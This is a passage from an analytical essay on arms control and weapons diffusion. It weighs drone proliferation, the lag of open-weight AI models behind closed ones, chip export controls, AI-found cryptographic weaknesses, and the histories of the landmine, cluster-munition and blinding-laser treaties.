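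Alternatively, American conduct may have already set a permissive precedent, so that no later declaration could have achieved much. The timing fits, because most of the strikes outside battlefields came before the 2015 policy. Zenko and Kreps report that a Chinese anti-drugs official described a plan to kill a trafficker in Myanmar with a drone carrying 20 kilograms of explosive. But his superiors rejected the plan because they wanted the man alive, and the official did not say that he got the idea from the United States.

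It's hard to show that the precedent caused much of what followed. Turkey has used drones to kill Kurdish militants in Iraq and Syria, but it had already been bombing them in Iraq with piloted aircraft for decades. Better evidence would be governments citing American legal arguments for strikes they would otherwise have found hard to defend. The American example probably made such strikes easier to justify, but they were also easier to order because drones are cheap and carry no pilot.

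Both readings can be partly right, since they concern different kinds of control. Export policy affected who got the drones and when, and American restraint in selling them probably delayed their spread by a few years. But it is not clear that selling more drones or carrying out fewer strikes would have given Washington much say over how a state such as Turkey used them, since Turkey built its own drones and had its own enemies.

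### How hard is it to copy a leader's weapons?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons are much harder to copy than older ones. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had a comparable ship in service within about three years. China has had far more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite extensive spying. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that its designers constantly run into problems they couldn't have foreseen from any blueprint. Solving those problems takes experience, which spies can't steal. In earlier work they made a similar argument about drones, pointing out that even rich European states had struggled to build advanced ones.

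Horowitz instead asks whether a state can afford an innovation and reorganise its forces to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he predicts that expensive innovations spread to few states, and that those requiring large changes in training, doctrine and promotion spread slowly even if cheap. The need to reorganise can also hurt the leader. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but Japan and the United States reorganised their navies around them more successfully. Horowitz also expects technologies with a large civilian market to spread faster, because private firms pay for much of the development and sell the results widely.

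Evidence from drones gives each side some support. As Gilli and Gilli expected, few states have built anything as capable as large American drones such as the Reaper. But Turkey built a simpler drone that was good enough to destroy tanks, and armies that could never have run the American system learned to use it. The United States kept its technical lead but lost control over who could carry out a drone strike. That kind of control depends on when others have weapons good enough to do damage, which may be long before they catch up with the leader.

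Military AI doesn't fall neatly on either side, because it has several ingredients that spread in different ways.

| Ingredient | How hard it is to copy | What a leader can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Expensive to train, but a finished model copies perfectly | Access, until someone steals, publishes or matches the model |
| Chips | Very hard, because making them takes rare machines and long experience | Sales, rental and manufacturing equipment |
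| Military data | Easy to copy once stolen, but often specific to one army's sensors and enemies | Recordings and test results |
| Integration into forces | Slow, because it means changing how units plan, train and fight | Advice and joint training |

Gilli and Gilli's argument applies best to chips and worst to models, since a thief who copies a model's files has the whole model and doesn't need its designers' experience. Horowitz's argument applies to integrating models into armed forces. An army could download a model in an afternoon but take years to trust it, train officers to question it and connect it to its artillery. In a 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a single weapon, and expected specialised military uses to spread more slowly than the civilian research they build on. This implies that a state may have a long lead in military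 AI even when its lead in models is short, and that the leader may be an organisation that learned fast in a recent war rather than the one with the best model.

### The gap between closed and open-weight models

The companies with the strongest AI models mostly keep them closed, so customers send requests to the company's computers and never hold a copy of the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set in training that determine what it does, and no company or government can recall them afterwards. The time between the release of a closed model and an equally good open-weight one therefore roughly shows how long companies can decide who uses a given ability.

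On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a broad index of tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 had since reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Earlier releases in the comparison were 71 to 130 days behind at launch, so there is no obvious trend.

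The gap looks longer in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI combines results from several cybersecurity tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That put it between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Epoch therefore put the lag at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the same figure. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

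Two other estimates fall in the same range. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites the institute's July estimate that open models lag by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, an advocate of open models, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task a model can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

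| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 4–7 months |

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks to compare models over time. For example, if the best models already answer nearly every question on an old test, a weaker model can seem to catch up merely because the leaders' scores have little room to rise.

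These figures compare models that the public can use and don't measure military strength. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Armed forces may also have versions trained on secret data. The figures compare closed models with open-weight ones rather than America with China, so an American model can be three months behind a Chinese one in the same ranking. The tests also don't measure whether a model works when an enemy is jamming its sensors, or whether officers know when to ignore it.

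The scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each country can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If both countries had the same model and devoted the same share of their chips to it, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. That could matter more than three months' difference in quality if a task needs many attempts, such as searching a large network for a way in. But most of this capacity belongs to companies that use it for other things, and Chinese companies can rent some of the capacity outside China.

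A lead of three to seven months is very short compared with the time arms control negotiations can take. The talks that produced the ABM Treaty took about two and a half years. A state could stay three months ahead throughout such talks, but its rival, and perhaps everyone else, would be able to match the capabilities it started with long before the talks ended. The leading state could still bargain over what it was about to build, if the rival believed it would stay ahead.

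### Chips as a means of supply control

Chips give the United States a stronger position than models do. The most advanced AI chips depend on American designs, and other countries' factories need American tools and software to make them. Until China can make enough comparable chips, its alternatives are much worse than the American product, so refusing to sell hurts China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in chip supplies.

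Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting access to chips in other countries. A company in Beijing could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia with American chips and train a model there without importing anything. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule restricted this too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls.

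Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small cluster for a company that trains leading models. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

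The rule also tightens control of advanced chips, the AI ingredient that is hardest to copy, by requiring licences for those going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Many American companies operating there are exempt. At the same time, the rule formally removed most of a Biden-era rule that would have controlled the export of some model weights, the ingredient that is easiest to copy.

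A week later, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it lost all overseas computing. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) retells the same Reuters report and adds that Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but may now delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

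To estimate the effect of a delay like Moonshot's, suppose that each new Kimi model is two months behind the best closed model on release, and that Moonshot publishes one every six months. The lag grows to eight months just before the next release and averages five. If releases come every twelve months but are still two months behind when they appear, the lag grows to fourteen months and averages eight. The controls would then have added about three months to the average lag. They could add more if having less computing power also made each release weaker, or less if another Chinese company published a better model in between.

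These reports are forecasts by people with an interest in how Washington sees the rule, and they came only a week after it took effect. GLM-5.5 was also due the same month, so some of its delay probably has other causes. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes one such cause, a clampdown by American AI companies on methods that Chinese developers had relied on. The best known is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from restrictions on chips and how much from restrictions on distillation.

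Companies have also evaded the controls. Stewart reports that Epoch found trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. This helps to explain why Malaysia is on the new list. A Chinese customer could also try to stay below the threshold by renting from many unconnected data centres. This would work reasonably well for running a finished model but much less well for training a large one, because training needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly.

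Export controls also lead their targets to find substitutes. Chinese developers rented chips abroad instead of importing them, and used distillation to reduce the computing they needed. Chinese companies such as Huawei make their own AI chips, and each American restriction gives them more customers at home. The refusal to sell drones to Turkey carried the same risk of helping domestic producers. Chips are much harder to make than medium-sized drones, so the American chip controls will probably work for longer, but the case for them depends on what Washington does with the extra months.

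Washington may miss the advantages of having chips rented out rather than sold. A seller can't take back a chip, but a data centre can cut off a renter at any time and can see roughly how much computing each customer uses. Licensing could preserve these advantages if officials granted some licences and attached conditions on use. If they refuse nearly all, Chinese developers will have no American supplier, so Washington will no longer be able to threaten to cut them off or learn how much computing they use.

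Chip controls also do little to limit third countries' access to AI models. They may slow Moonshot down, but any government can download the Kimi model that Moonshot has already published, without promising anything to Washington or Beijing. American companies can attach conditions to their own models, but as with drones, the second-best supplier limits what the best one can demand. A customer that dislikes the American conditions can switch to Kimi and give up only about three months of progress.

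### Keeping discoveries secret

A leader can also restrict a dangerous ability by keeping its workings secret or by giving it only to people it trusts. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software weaknesses and build complete attacks on them by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within about five months, Z.ai had released an open-weight model with similar abilities.

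Those months were useful only where defenders repaired the software and users installed the repairs. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from repairs that Firefox's developers had made but users had not yet received. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the weakness was, so a defender's head start can end before everyone who needs the repair has it.

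In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers without putting anyone in immediate danger.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so a software patch can't fix them. Users have to move to newer standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal.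 They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

Withholding the methods has gained time, because an attacker who knows only that weaknesses exist must find them before starting work. But two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that others can too. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, both knew the secret before anyone announced it. If not, there are more weaknesses for a third party to find. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

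We can only guess how much time they have, but the measured gaps give a rough idea. If models as capable as the unreleased ones go on sale in February 2027, and open-weight models match them three to seven months later, then sometime between May and September anyone could download a model able to repeat the discovery. A foreign laboratory with a strong private model, or an intelligence agency with good mathematicians, could repeat it sooner. The companies would have moved their own systems to new standards by the end of June, but hospitals, banks and small governments may well take longer. Moving to new standards also does not protect messages that a spy has already recorded and can decrypt later.

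The announcement showed rival laboratories that AI models can find weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day, and Soviet engineers could design their own locks for nuclear weapons once they knew that such locks existed. But saying nothing would have left everyone else with little reason to hurry to replace that cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how badly the compromise between disclosure and silence went at first. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for an immediate speed-up in adopting new standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while officials insisted the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge the danger, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

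## Does joining arms control early preserve influence over the rules?

Export controls and secrecy usually prolong a state's lead by months or a few years. The state can use that time to help write rules while the technology is new. Joining an agreement early might preserve its influence over the text, which states sign, or what states do afterwards. A state can have one of these kinds of influence without the others.

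Britain helped shape an early ban on certain bullets but could not control how other governments later used its wording. In 1868 Russia proposed banning small explosive bullets, and Britain secured a clause limiting the ban to wars between signatories, all of them European. This left Britain free to use such bullets in its colonies. By the late 1890s Britain was making the dum-dum, a bullet that expands in the body instead of exploding. Other governments moved to ban dum-dums too, citing language that Britain had approved in 1868, and Britain gave way in 1907.

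Joining early can mean joining early in a weapon's life, before armies depend on it, or early in the campaign to limit it, which may start decades later. The United States was early in the campaign against landmines, although they were already a very old weapon. It joined the campaign against blinding lasers late, but before any army had fielded them.

### The landmine treaty

An anti-personnel landmine explodes when someone steps on it or comes near it, sometimes long after the war has ended. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) allowed these mines but restricted their use near towns. Many armies ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines were in the ground in 68 countries, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022).

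The United States suspended its exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, and in September 1994 President Clinton called at the United Nations for their eventual elimination. But when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban, and any member could block one because decisions required consensus. Canada then invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa in October 1996 and challenged them to negotiate a treaty within a year. Erickson's *Changing History?* describes how Canada and a core group of small states worked with campaigners and the Red Cross outside the UN, where no single government could block the text. The United States wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, a UN body that works by consensus, and joined the Canadian process only in August 1997.

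At the final talks in Oslo the next month, the American delegation asked for:

- an exception for mines defending South Korea
- up to nine years to comply
- a right to withdraw from the treaty during a war
- a definition that would let it keep the self-destructing anti-personnel mines it packs alongside anti-tank mines
- stronger verification.

The organisers refused to weaken the ban with exceptions, and the United States left without a deal. The last exception it requested was for the small anti-personnel mines that protected its anti-tank mines. The treaty's definition of a banned mine covers these, but not the devices that several European armies used for the same purpose, which explode when someone tries to move the anti-tank mine.

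In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The United States had called for the elimination of anti-personnel mines three years earlier, but this gave it almost no influence over the treaty's text. It also had little influence over who joined, since most of its allies signed without it.

The Mine Ban Treaty probably influenced American conduct more than the United States influenced the treaty. Clinton promised in 1998 to join by 2006 if the Pentagon could find alternatives to anti-personnel mines. Bush dropped that aim in 2004 but gave up mines that stay active indefinitely. Obama renounced anti-personnel mines outside Korea in 2014, Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024, and the second Trump administration reversed his restrictions in December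 2025. American forces are known to have used anti-personnel mines only once since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. The treaty's stigma may explain some of that restraint, but the United States also fought few wars in which it had a border or a long front to defend.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have withdrawn from the Ottawa Treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty during its war with Russia, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit this.

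In 1997 the United States sought a right to withdraw from the mine ban treaty in wartime, but the organisers refused. Under the treaty, withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. If the organisers had accepted the American request, Ukraine could have left lawfully, and its neighbours might have waited to see whether they needed to leave. But such a right would also have weakened the ban during wars, when mines do the most damage.

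Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes this to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The rise reveals little about the European withdrawals, because ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes it mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. The withdrawals also leave some of the treaty's achievements intact. By 2022 states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams destroyed another 115,000 mines in 2025.

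### Cluster munitions and absent allies

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Some fail to explode and then act like landmines. Campaigners used the landmine model again, and Norway began negotiations outside the UN in 2007. The United States stayed away. It wanted the CCW to regulate these weapons instead, and thought better fuses could solve the problem.

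The United States still got part of what it wanted because its allies joined the negotiations. American officials had warned that a broad ban on assisting with cluster munitions could make it illegal for allied officers to fight alongside American forces. Britain, Canada and Australia, among others, shared this worry, since their own soldiers would be the ones breaking the law. The landmine treaty has no clause on joint operations, and several of these governments had issued statements saying that it allowed such operations. They secured a clause in the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. Members may take part in operations with non-members that use cluster munitions, but may not use the weapons themselves or ask for them when the choice of munitions is entirely theirs. They must also discourage others from using cluster munitions.

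Allies also shaped the treaty's definition of a cluster munition. It excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, picks out a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. Australia made sure the treaty allowed its SMArt artillery shell, which releases two anti-tank submunitions. Erickson argues that some sceptical governments signed because of compromises like these.

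This is decent evidence that a state can influence a treaty's text without attending the talks, but the clause on joint operations served American interests because the allies were mainly protecting their own. The United States had less success in getting them to stay out of the treaty.

Ninety-four states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008. That year, the Pentagon promised to stop using its least reliable cluster munitions after 2018, but it dropped the deadline in 2017. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025, so the security fears that weakened the landmine ban have affected this treaty too.

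### Blinding lasers

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on lasers meant to blind soldiers. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, but many governments thought blinding lasers were science fiction. The Red Cross spent several years gathering medical and military experts to persuade them otherwise, and in 1994 it published a pamphlet comparing lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

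The United States at first resisted a ban on blinding lasers. Its army was developing at least ten laser systems, although Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, notes that they seem to have been meant mostly for use against optical sensors rather than eyes. In early 1995, two laser weapons that could blind people, one of them Chinese, went on sale. Human Rights Watch was also campaigning hard in Washington. In September, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon would not use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. The army cancelled a laser programme shortly before the negotiators met.

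Six weeks after Perry's announcement, CCW members adopted a protocol that uses almost the same phrase to define what it bans. Earlier drafts had been broader. The protocol allows lasers that temporarily dazzle people or disable optical equipment, and it does not cover accidental blinding by other military lasers. The American delegation was probably a major reason for the narrower ban, although other armies also wanted to keep their laser rangefinders.

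The United States therefore shaped this text despite joining the campaign nine years late. It had a few advantages it had lacked at Oslo. The weapon was not yet in service, so no American war plan depended on it. The CCW's consensus rule gave Washington a veto over the protocol. It was also easy to separate what Washington wanted to keep from what the campaigners wanted to ban.

The timing fits the pattern of leading states accepting limits when rivals begin to catch up. The Pentagon found a ban more attractive once anyone could buy a laser to use on American troops. But the campaign for a ban was at its strongest in the same months, so it is hard to say whether the campaign or the spread of lasers mattered more.

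The ban has held so far. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, 110 states had ratified the protocol by July 2024. No army is known to have fielded a banned weapon. The protocol has no inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban has lasted partly because it is so narrow, and because an army can get much the same effect from a laser that only dazzles.

### Why some American requests succeeded

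The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets humanitarian criteria for exporting conventional weapons. According to Erickson, the United States was the main opponent of a binding treaty until late 2009, and the organisers delayed negotiations until they had its support. They thought a treaty needed at least one of the two largest exporters, the United States and Russia, to be taken seriously. To keep US support, they made the language more flexible, left out rules on arming non-state groups, and agreed to negotiate by consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria then used the consensus rule to block the treaty, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 154 votes to 3.

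| Agreement | When the United States began to support a treaty | Was the weapon in wide use? | Could one state block the text? | American terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Six weeks before the end | No | Yes | Mostly accepted |
| Landmines, 1997 | Three years before the end | Yes | No | Refused |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Never | Yes | No | Partly accepted, through allies |
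| Arms trade, 2013 | About three years before the end | Yes | Yes, until the final vote | Mostly accepted |

In these four cases, joining the campaign sooner did not bring more influence over the text. The United States had the most influence when it could block an agreement, or when others thought the treaty would achieve little without US participation. A state that gives up landmines protects its own farmers whatever the United States does, so the organisers at Oslo could refuse US demands and still have a useful treaty. Rules on the arms trade do much less good if the United States, the largest exporter, ignores them.

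States that influenced a treaty's text did not always join the treaty. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. The treaty kept the flexible language that its parties had accepted to win American support.

### The case for waiting

Early rules may ban the wrong thing, bind only careful states, or become obsolete. The attempts before 1914 to limit bombing from the air had all three problems.

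The 1899 Hague declaration banned dropping explosives from balloons for only five years, because balloons were then very inaccurate and governments expected better ones soon. Britain refused to join. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aeroplanes had been flying for almost four years. France, Germany and Italy opposed renewal because each had made progress in aviation. Britain now supported the ban because aircraft threatened its naval advantage. Several important powers, including France, Germany, Japan and Russia, did not ratify the renewed declaration, so it did not bind them.

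The 1907 conference also banned the bombardment "by whatever means" of undefended towns. This made sense for an army, which can march into an undefended town. But an aircraft can attack a city far behind the front, where it is less clear what counts as defended, and where factories and railway stations stand among houses. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. In August 1914 a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany later carried out 78 air raids on Britain, killing about 1,400 people.

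Alfred Mahan, an American naval officer and delegate in 1899, made a different argument for waiting. He opposed banning poison gas shells because nobody had developed them yet, so nobody could show that they were crueler than other weapons. Governments often do need evidence of harm. The landmine campaign succeeded in the 1990s partly because aid workers had by then documented what mines did to civilians, while in the 1970s the major powers could still blame civilian casualties on badly trained armies. But waiting for evidence means waiting until a weapon has hurt people, as gas did at Ypres in 1915.

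A rule can also restrict the states that accept it while their rivals remain free to ignore it. Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and in June 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that Russian forces had used at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine, which had given up the right to use them. The governments that have since left the treaty were clearly aware of this. But any agreement has this problem when a dangerous neighbour refuses to join, whether states write it early or late.

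Defenders of early rules answer that states can fix their flaws later. Modern ammunition has made the 1868 ban's 400-gram limit obsolete, and armies now routinely use small explosive rounds against vehicles and equipment. But they have mostly kept to the ban's purpose, which was to stop bullets from exploding inside people. The early limits on bombing also gave later negotiators a starting point, and in 1977 governments agreed on detailed rules to protect civilians from air attack. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* notes that weaker agreements preceded all six treaties it examines, including those on landmines and chemical weapons.

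This point is reasonable, but it rests on six successful treaties, each preceded by a weaker agreement. Any weak agreements that led nowhere would be missing from that sample, so it does not show that weak agreements usually lead to strong ones. The rules on bombing also took seventy years to mature, and air raids killed hundreds of thousands of people in that time.

Scharre and Lamberth think early rules will last longer if they address what a weapon is meant to do rather than its technical details. The laser protocol does this by banning weapons designed to blind, whatever their power or wavelength.

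### Do interests harden once armies have the weapon?

The main argument against waiting is that a weapon gains defenders once armies buy it. Officers train with it, planners rely on it and companies profit from it. By the time states negotiated over cluster munitions, at least 34 countries had produced them and at least 77 held stocks. In 2014, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman and the lawyer Daniel Reisner, whom the Heritage Foundation quotes, saw a "probably short-lived" opportunity to develop rules for autonomous weapons before armies fielded them in large numbers. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. If so, the opportunity may be even shorter for AI.

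Waiting has two effects that pull in opposite directions, since governments learn what a weapon is worth but also become attached to it. Suppose a new weapon will turn out to be either useful or disappointing. If useful, it is worth 10 to each state, even though its rivals have it too. If disappointing, it is worth −5, because the danger outweighs the benefit. A ban is worth 0. If q is the chance that the weapon proves useful, going without a ban is worth

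10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5.

States should accept an early ban if q, the probability that the weapon meets expectations, is below one third. If they wait to find out whether it does, they will accept a ban only if the weapon disappoints, which has a probability of 1 − q.

| Chance that the weapon proves useful | Can states agree on an early ban? | Chance of a ban if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 80% |
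| 50% | No | 50% |

States can agree to ban a weapon early if nobody expects much from it, and waiting risks losing that chance. An early ban is not available when governments have high hopes for a weapon, but they may accept one later if it disappoints them.

Now suppose fielding the weapon creates supporters who raise its value to their government by 6. Even a disappointing weapon is then worth 1, so states refuse to ban it, and in either row, a ban is no longer possible after waiting.

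Weapons differ in how much support they gain. Poison gas disappointed the armies that used it in the First World War, and most of their governments accepted a ban on its use in 1925, although some officers argued for keeping it. Many states gave up landmines they had stockpiled for decades. The United States did not, largely because of its plans for defending South Korea. A state's interest in keeping a weapon does seem to harden, but mostly when the state has a particular use for it, which a leading state is more likely than most to have.

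### Watts's six criteria

When a state joins arms control may matter less than the weapon being controlled. Watts examined attempts to regulate weapons from poison and the crossbow to cluster munitions and identified six features that affect whether states will tolerate limits.

| Feature | Effect on regulation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Weapons that reach otherwise protected enemies, or might win wars, resist limits | Aircraft, nuclear weapons |
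| Novelty | Mixed: states accepted some early rules and resisted others | Accepted for gas, resisted for submarines |
| Deployment | Weapons not yet in wide use are somewhat easier to limit | Blinding lasers |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons whose wounds doctors can't treat in the usual way are easier to limit | Fragments that X-rays can't detect |
| Disruptiveness | Weapons that threaten the established military order resist limits, even when the powerful want them | The crossbow |
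| Notoriety | Public disgust makes limits easier | Landmines |

Two of these features, novelty and deployment, concern timing. Watts found no consistent effect of novelty and only a modest effect of deployment. Wide deployment makes a ban harder but does not rule one out. Landmines were common and fairly effective, but campaigners made them notorious enough that most states abandoned them.

Watts argues that powerful states have often tried to use law to preserve an advantage that a disruptive new weapon threatened, and that these attempts have almost always failed. Britain tried several times to have submarines banned because they endangered its navy, but states with weaker navies had good reason to keep them.

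The criteria make a good checklist but a weak theory, because Watts derived them from the same history they explain and gave them no weights. Landmines were widely deployed and caused wounds that field hospitals knew how to treat, so two of the criteria predict that restrictions on them would fail, and their notoriety is then used to explain why restrictions succeeded. With six features to choose from, one can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Watts admits that politics, culture and even individual personalities may matter more than a weapon's technical features, and that limits on a weapon's use can succeed where a ban would fail. Applying the criteria in advance is a fairer test. Watts (2016) did this in *Autonomous weapons* and thought states were unlikely to agree soon on specific rules for such weapons, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective they would be.

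### Does timing still matter once other causes are considered?

Scharre and Lamberth build on Watts's work with a survey of 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty. They explain the outcomes by how desirable and how feasible control was. In their account, control is desirable when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and feasible when the limit is clear, armies can comply, states can check on one another, and few states need to agree. They consider military value the most important factor in whether states want a limit. They think fear of retaliation is what keeps states to a limit, and cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

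They also found that complete bans last better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They judge the 1997 ban on landmines generally successful, whereas the 1980 rules failed. This complicates Watts's finding that states are more willing to restrict the use of a common weapon than to ban it, because the restrictions they accept more readily may be harder to keep. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* draws the opposite lesson from landmines, and argues from a stricter CCW protocol of 1996 that regulation can work better than a ban. One advantage of that protocol is that the United States, Russia and China are members.

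If timing mattered much on its own, early limits should have held better than late ones for similarly useful weapons. The next table sorts some of the clearer cases roughly by usefulness. The outcomes largely follow Scharre and Lamberth's judgements.

| | Governments expected limited use | Governments expected great use |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits agreed before wide use** | Held: blinding lasers, undetectable fragments, nuclear weapons on the seabed. Failed: poison gas (1899) | Failed: bombing from the air |
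| **Limits agreed after wide use** | Mostly held: expanding bullets, poison gas (1925) | Failed: submarine attacks on merchant ships |

A weapon's usefulness is a better predictor of whether limits on it held than the timing of those limits. Early limits on aircraft failed, while late limits on gas largely held. Gas is especially informative because the same weapon was banned both early and late. The early ban failed when armies still hoped gas might break a stalemate. The later ban mostly held in combat between the major powers, after they had learned that gas would not do so.

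Whether these rules held depended less than one might expect on how many states had the weapon or how easily violations could be detected. Dozens of states held landmines, and the treaty has no formal inspections, yet most members destroyed their stocks. Only a few navies had large submarine fleets in the 1930s, and sinking a merchant ship without warning was easy to detect, but the rules against it collapsed soon after war began. These factors probably matter more for weapons that could decide a war, because a state that discovers a rival's cheating too late could lose.

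Usefulness is hard to rely on as an explanation, though, because governments' views of it change. Finland and Poland joined the landmine treaty in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, and left after Russia invaded Ukraine. The explanation also becomes circular if a weapon is judged to be of little use because states agreed to ban it. Among banned weapons, blinding lasers would probably have been useful to some armies, and chemical weapons can still slow an enemy by forcing its troops to fight in masks.

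There are also too few cases to separate the effect of timing from that of other factors. Preventive bans are rare, and most of those that lasted covered weapons that governments did not much want. The table has no case of an early limit on a very useful weapon holding, so we can't tell from it whether joining early would help with such a weapon or whether nothing would. The cases are not independent either, because the cluster munitions campaign copied the landmine campaign and the United States was the reluctant power in all four modern negotiations compared here.

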